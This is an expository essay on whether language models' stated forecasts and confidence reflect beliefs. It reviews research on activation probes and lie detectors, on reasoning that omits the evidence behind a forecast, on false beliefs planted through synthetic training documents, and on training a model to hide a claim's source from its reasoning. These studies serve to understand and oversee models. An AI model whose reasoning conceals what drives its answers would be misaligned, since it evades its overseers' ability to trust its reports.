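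Even when a model's stated confidence predicts its choices, it may not be an estimate of whether its answer is true. In an experiment in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model answered a question and rated its confidence before learning that it could either show its answer to a user or say "I don't know". The rating predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right. With ratings on a scale of ten labeled levels, concordance was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for the decision than for correctness across eight combinations of model and test. In most of these combinations, confidence computed from token probabilities predicted the decision little or no better than it predicted correctness.

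Ratings could predict a model's decisions better than they predict correctness even if they were honest estimates of correctness. If a model always showed answers it rated above 70% and withheld the rest, its ratings would predict its decisions perfectly, even if they were only a rough guide to the truth. Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted the decision but was barely better than chance at predicting correctness. He concludes that a confidence rating mostly expresses how ready the model is to stand behind its answer.

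If the same holds for forecasts, a stated 80% might reliably guide a model's actions and still not be a belief by Hofweber and colleagues' proposed standard, which requires beliefs to aim at truth. But it may not hold, because a model that forecasts a strike usually hasn't given an earlier answer that it could stick to.

### From points to money

The evidence linking forecasts to choices is strongest for yes-or-no decisions with imaginary stakes. Real decisions usually have more options. A company facing a possible dock strike could reroute half its cargo, wait a week for news of the talks, or buy insurance. The best plan would depend on how long a strike might last as well as how likely it is. Smolin and Wilder name tasks beyond single decisions as an important next step.

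Only one of their domains, the social science experiments, is close to forecasting. The model must predict a result from a description of what participants will see, but researchers had already run the experiments, so the results may have leaked into its training text. Diagnosing kidney disease and identifying the werewolf both involve facts that are already settled when the model answers. Metaculus questions require real forecasts, but Pal and colleagues tested older models on them, using a prompt with the problems described above.

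Agents that trade on prediction markets make forecasts about open questions, and money depends on them. But in many of these systems, the model doesn't choose the trades. They match its forecasts because programmers arranged it that way, so they don't test whether the model acts on what it forecasts. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes an agent that collects a model's probabilities every two hours and passes them to a separate program, which places the orders on Kalshi, a prediction market. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) argues that choosing markets, sizing bets and limiting risk are separate skills from forecasting, and it also gives them to a program with fixed rules.

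When models have more control over their bets, those with similar forecasts can bet differently. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four models over the tournament's 104 matches and found that they made similar predictions but differed sharply in betting discipline. The models may share beliefs but differ in their appetite for risk, or their forecasts may have little influence on their bets. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could change a model's forecast of one match, for example by giving it news of an injury, and check whether its bets on that match change to fit.

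A close match between forecast and action can also mean very little. In *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), AI agents looked for ways to predict stock returns, then reported whether they had found one and how likely it was to beat a simple benchmark on later data. In all 3,990 runs of the main experiments with commercial models, the agent reported success exactly when its stated probability was at least 0.5. But the agent supplied both the verdict and the probability, so it could easily make them agree. The probability also added almost nothing to predictions of which methods would work. When Claude Opus reported success, it gave its method an average 59% chance of beating the benchmark, but only 41% of those methods did.

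## What a model's internal activations show about its forecasts

A model that writes both a forecast and a verdict can easily make them agree, so some researchers look at its activations instead. These are the long lists of numbers that each layer produces, one list per token, and passes to the next layer as the model processes text. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights can record them. Researchers can then train a probe, the kind of small classifier that recovered the Othello board, to predict from the activations whether a forecast will turn out right.

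### How to train a probe on forecasts

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, did this with Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that the company Eternis trained to forecast. Their questions, such as where a rapper facing a terror charge will have his first court hearing, need a short answer instead of a yes or no. The prompt usually supplies about five news articles. The model writes out its reasoning, then an answer such as "Westminster Magistrates' Court" and its probability that the answer is right.

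To train a probe, the researchers first run the model on tens of thousands of questions that have already resolved and have another model mark each answer right or wrong. They record the activations from one layer while the model reads the prompt and reasons, stopping before the final answer. In the simplest version, they average the activations over all the tokens, which gives one list of numbers, a, for each forecast. The probe turns this list into a probability that the answer is right,

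p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·a + b))

where w gives a weight to each number in the list and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b and leaves the model itself alone. The penalty for each forecast is −ln p if the answer was right and −ln(1 − p) if it was wrong, so a probe that says 0.8 loses 0.22 or 1.61. Like the Brier score, this penalty is lowest on average for probabilities that match the true frequency, so training pushes the probe toward good calibration.

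If a probe does well on new questions, the activations contain information related to whether the answer is right, but the model may not use that information, and the information may not even be about the forecast.

Sarfati and colleagues tried all 36 layers, several points in the reasoning and three ways of combining the tokens. They chose a probe of layer 21, late in the reasoning, based on how activations vary together across tokens. They seem to have chosen it partly by its results on the 302 test questions, which would make it look slightly better than it is.

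### Better calibrated, but not always better informed

The model's stated probabilities were too high. Answers it gave a probability of 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and answers it gave 0.75 were right only 44% of the time. The probe roughly halved the average calibration gap. The table also includes two general-purpose models from Zhipu. The ranking columns show how often a right answer got a higher probability than a wrong one; guessing would give 0.50.

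| Model | Gap, stated | Gap, probe | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

The probe on the Eternis model had learned from thousands of outcomes, but nobody had corrected the model's stated probabilities in the same way, so the probe's smaller gap doesn't show that the activations contained a better forecast. A researcher could remove much of the gap without looking at activations, by using past answers to make a table that replaces every 0.93 with 0.70 and every 0.75 with 0.44. The table wouldn't change the ranking of the answers, and the probe ranked them no better than the stated probabilities did.

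In a separate test on competition mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues used past results to correct one model's stated confidence. The corrected confidence had a calibration gap of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, but the probe still ranked answers better than any of the alternatives.

The GLM results are better evidence that activations contain something the stated probability leaves out, because no relabeling of the stated numbers could improve their ranking. The reasoning sometimes mentioned the answer or a probability early, which could have helped the probe. With those cases removed, the probe's lead in ranking for GLM-4.7-Flash fell from 0.099 to 0.055, which isn't clearly above zero. For GLM-4.5-Air, the lead held up at 0.110, which is clearly above zero. Unlike the Eternis model, neither GLM model was specially trained to forecast. That training may have taught the Eternis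 model to state what its activations already contained, but the models differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Earlier searches for truth

Researchers looked for signs of truth in activations before anyone applied the method to forecasts. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on simple statements about six subjects, such as "The hyena has a freshwater habitat", and tested each probe on a subject it hadn't seen. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that the probes were 71% accurate, compared with 53% for asking the model whether the statement was true.

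Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to do without labels. They gave a probe pairs of opposite statements and trained it to minimize

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are its probabilities for the two statements. The first term is small if the probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is near 0. The resulting probes were often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. But the formula can't recover a forecast of 30%. Probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 incur a penalty of 0.09, while 0.01 and 0.99 incur only 0.0001, so training pushes every answer toward certainty.

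In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt both methods on the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA. Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific statements. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. Adding the original statements and some other negations to the training data raised it only to between 53% and 60%. Probes like Burns and colleagues' were right 50% to 57% of the time, and most had learned only which sentence in each pair contained a "not".

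These failures show that the probes had found something other than beliefs, but LLaMA could still have beliefs. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) found that methods that don't use labels tend to pick up whatever feature is most prominent. They expect it to remain difficult to distinguish a model's knowledge from that of a character it is simulating, and interpreting a forecast as a character's depends on that distinction.

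Newer probes have a similar weakness. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to have hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. Detectors based on activations worked better on more capable models when the models had been told to lie, but they did much worse on these 13. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

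### What the model uses and what the probe adds

Levinstein and Herrmann explain the difficulty with a story about an uncle whose stock tips are always wrong. His nephew can make excellent forecasts by reversing every tip. Those forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but they aren't the uncle's beliefs, and he keeps buying the wrong stocks. A probe is like the nephew because it is trained to turn activations into accurate probabilities, regardless of what the model does with those activations.

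The Eternis probe could have succeeded in either of two ways. The activations might encode that the articles leave the location of the hearing open, information the model doesn't use when it writes 0.93. Alternatively, the activations might encode only that the question is about a court, and the probe might have learned from its labels, rather than from the activations, that the model usually gets such questions right.

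Other results in the study make the second explanation plausible. When the articles contained the answer, the model was right 86% to 94% of the time, compared with 26% to 33% when they didn't. A probe could therefore gain some accuracy just by detecting an answer in the prompt. Probes applied to only the prompt, before any reasoning, ranked answers about as well as the final probe. These early probes can only separate easy questions from hard ones, because all runs on a question share the same prompt.

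In the GLM experiments, probes trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance. This shows that the activations are related to correctness, but a probe trained on the true labels could be detecting topic or difficulty, which are also related to correctness. It would be more informative to train a separate classifier on the same labels using only the text of the prompts and reasoning. If that classifier did as well as the probe, there would be little reason to treat the probe's output as the model's own judgment.

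*Before the Choice* (2026) faces the same problem with decisions. It searches a model's activations for information about the path the model is about to reject, and concludes that researchers who find such information must also show how it arose and whether the model uses it.

### When the reasoning leaves out the evidence

To test whether a model's written reasoning reliably shows what its forecast is based on, Sarfati and colleagues removed one news article at a time from the Eternis model's prompts. They ran each version three times and compared the average stated probability with that for the full prompt.

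Removing an article moved the forecast by more than 5 percentage points in 460 of 1,303 cases. In 107 of those 460 cases (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between runs of the same prompt. Sarfati and colleagues interpret these as cases in which the article influenced the forecast but the reasoning didn't reflect that influence.

The 23% is probably too high, because averages of three runs can differ by more than 5 points by chance. If a question's stated probability had a standard deviation of only 6.5 points between runs, chance would produce such a difference about a third of the time, which is how often it occurred. The measure of reasoning is also crude, because it compares words and strings of characters and could miss one decisive sentence in a long text.

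The model mentioned false evidence much more often. Sarfati and colleagues added one misleading article, written by Claude, to each of 489 questions. The model accepted and cited the article in 81.2% of them, and mentioned but resisted it in 14.7%. It followed the article without mentioning it in only 12 questions. An article written to mislead is probably more striking than an ordinary one, which would make the model more likely to mention it.

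Across both experiments, a probe's output moved in the same direction as the stated forecast 84% of the time, and 78.5% of the time in the 107 cases with unchanged reasoning. Sarfati and colleagues call the probe a "lie detector", which overstates what it did, because comparing the stated forecasts would have revealed the change without a probe. Chance could also explain part of the agreement, if the probe's output came from the same runs as the forecasts.

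In another experiment, the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answered without any reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer it most often gave after reasoning, and its average confidence on each question hardly changed. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. If most of a forecast is settled before the reasoning starts, the reasoning can easily omit something that influenced the forecast.

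This can be true even though Smolin and Wilder found that a model's reasoning explained about half of the variation in its answers about a single case. Different reasoning can push individual forecasts up or down while the average for the question stays the same.

### Past and future in activations

A forecaster needs to know which events are still to come. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) found evidence that models distinguish past from future in the verb tenses they predict. After "In 1960 there", a model is likely to continue with "was". If the year is far enough in the future, it is likely to continue with "will". Across 13 base models, the year at which the predicted tense changed from past to present or future was on average within about ten months of the end of the training data.

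In OLMo2-7B, a single direction in the activations at the year's last token controlled the choice of verb. Replacing the activation along this direction with the one from a different year changed the verb to suit the new year. Randomly chosen directions didn't have this effect.

The year a model states when asked and the year at which its verbs change tense depend on different things. The smaller OLMo2-1B was trained with a system prompt that gave the current year. When the year in the prompt was changed, the model stated the new year in 94.6% of 351 tests, but its verbs changed tense at that year in only 1.7%. The gap is smaller in some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-27B, which always stated the right year and used matching verbs in 53% of tests.

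This matters when a backtest prompts a model to forecast from a particular date. The model can repeat the date correctly while parts of its processing still use another year as the present. The study tested grammar, so it doesn't show how much this mismatch affects forecasts.

Other work suggests that models represent their own position in time. In *The Other Mind* (2025), larger models judged distances in time from a reference point of their own, and some neurons responded specifically to temporal information. But a probe that seems to separate past events from future ones may only be detecting which events the model has read about. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model in six stages and found that a probe could distinguish names learned in the first stage from those learned in the last with over 90% accuracy. Activations evidently carry information about when a model learned of something,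 which is distinct from when it happened.

### Facts planted by training

Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by training a model to believe something and checking what changes. *Believe It or Not* trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents for each false claim, for example that cakes normally bake at 450°F. The model then used the claim when it wrote code for an oven. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

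Stating the claim in a prompt also changed such answers, but the effect largely disappeared when the researchers challenged the model. Most of the claims learned in training survived, even when the prompt warned the model that it had just learned something false. A standard truth probe classified most of the claims as true whether they came from training or from a prompt, so passing the probe is poor evidence of a firmly held belief.

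A stricter probe, trained specifically to find the planted falsehoods, caught most of them. But it missed every one about events after the model's training cutoff, such as the claim that Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. The model would otherwise have had to forecast these events, but once training had supplied an outcome, the probe couldn't distinguish it from something the model had learned normally. The paper warns that even where the probe succeeded, "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief". For instance, artificial documents use more words that express surprise, and the probe could be detecting traces of that wording.

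In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train the model Qwen3-8B to believe any claim placed in a special tag. Their "belief rate" is the share of answers that act on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. The rate for new claims rose from 0.09 to 0.86 after the model was trained on documents about 10,000 other claims.

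Part of this increase is a change in how the model phrases its answers. When the original model went along with a claim, it almost always said where the claim came from, which counted as a failure. But someone who says "according to the port authority, the talks have collapsed" may fully believe it. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for leaving the source out of its reasoning as well as its answer, and they warn that training against the measure makes the measure harder to trust. Training a forecaster this way would produce reasoning that conceals its evidence.

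They therefore also checked which words the activations pointed toward as the model answered. The original model's activations pointed toward words such as "false" and "wrong" more for false claims than for true ones, but the trained model's did not. This is some evidence that training changed more than the model's wording, although it could also have suppressed those words without changing what the model treats as true.

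### Changing activations instead of reading them

The Eternis probe may read activations that track the model's forecast without influencing it. When Sarfati and colleagues removed an article, the probe's output and the stated forecast tended to move together, but the article could have affected each of them separately. To find out whether the forecast depends on the activations the probe reads, researchers would have to change those activations without changing the text.

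Such interventions have worked in other experiments. Swapping the years changed OLMo's verbs, and Kumaran and colleagues made Gemma 3 27B abstain less often by raising its internal confidence. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* describes an experiment in which strengthening activations associated with truthful answers raised a LLaMA model's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 36% to 65%. The model evidently contained information that normally had too little influence on its answers.

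Researchers could train a probe to predict from a model's activations whether events happen. Suppose the model gives a dockworkers' strike a 30% chance, and researchers shift its activations toward "yes" while it answers. If the answer stays at 30%, the model probably wasn't using what the probe read. If the answer rises to 50%, but the model still gives a 70% chance of no strike and books no space at another port, the shift has affected only the number it writes. If both probabilities and the booking decision change to fit a 50% chance of a strike, the activations function much like a belief. Because any large enough disturbance can change an answer, researchers would also need to check that an equally large shift in a random direction doesn't have the same effect.

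A successful intervention shows an effect only on the behavior that researchers test. Van Adrichem and colleagues edited the weights of a version of OLMo2-1B so that it used verb tenses as if the year were 1988. When they asked the edited model for the year, its output was still 2023, so checking only the verbs might have misled them into concluding that the model believed it was 1988.
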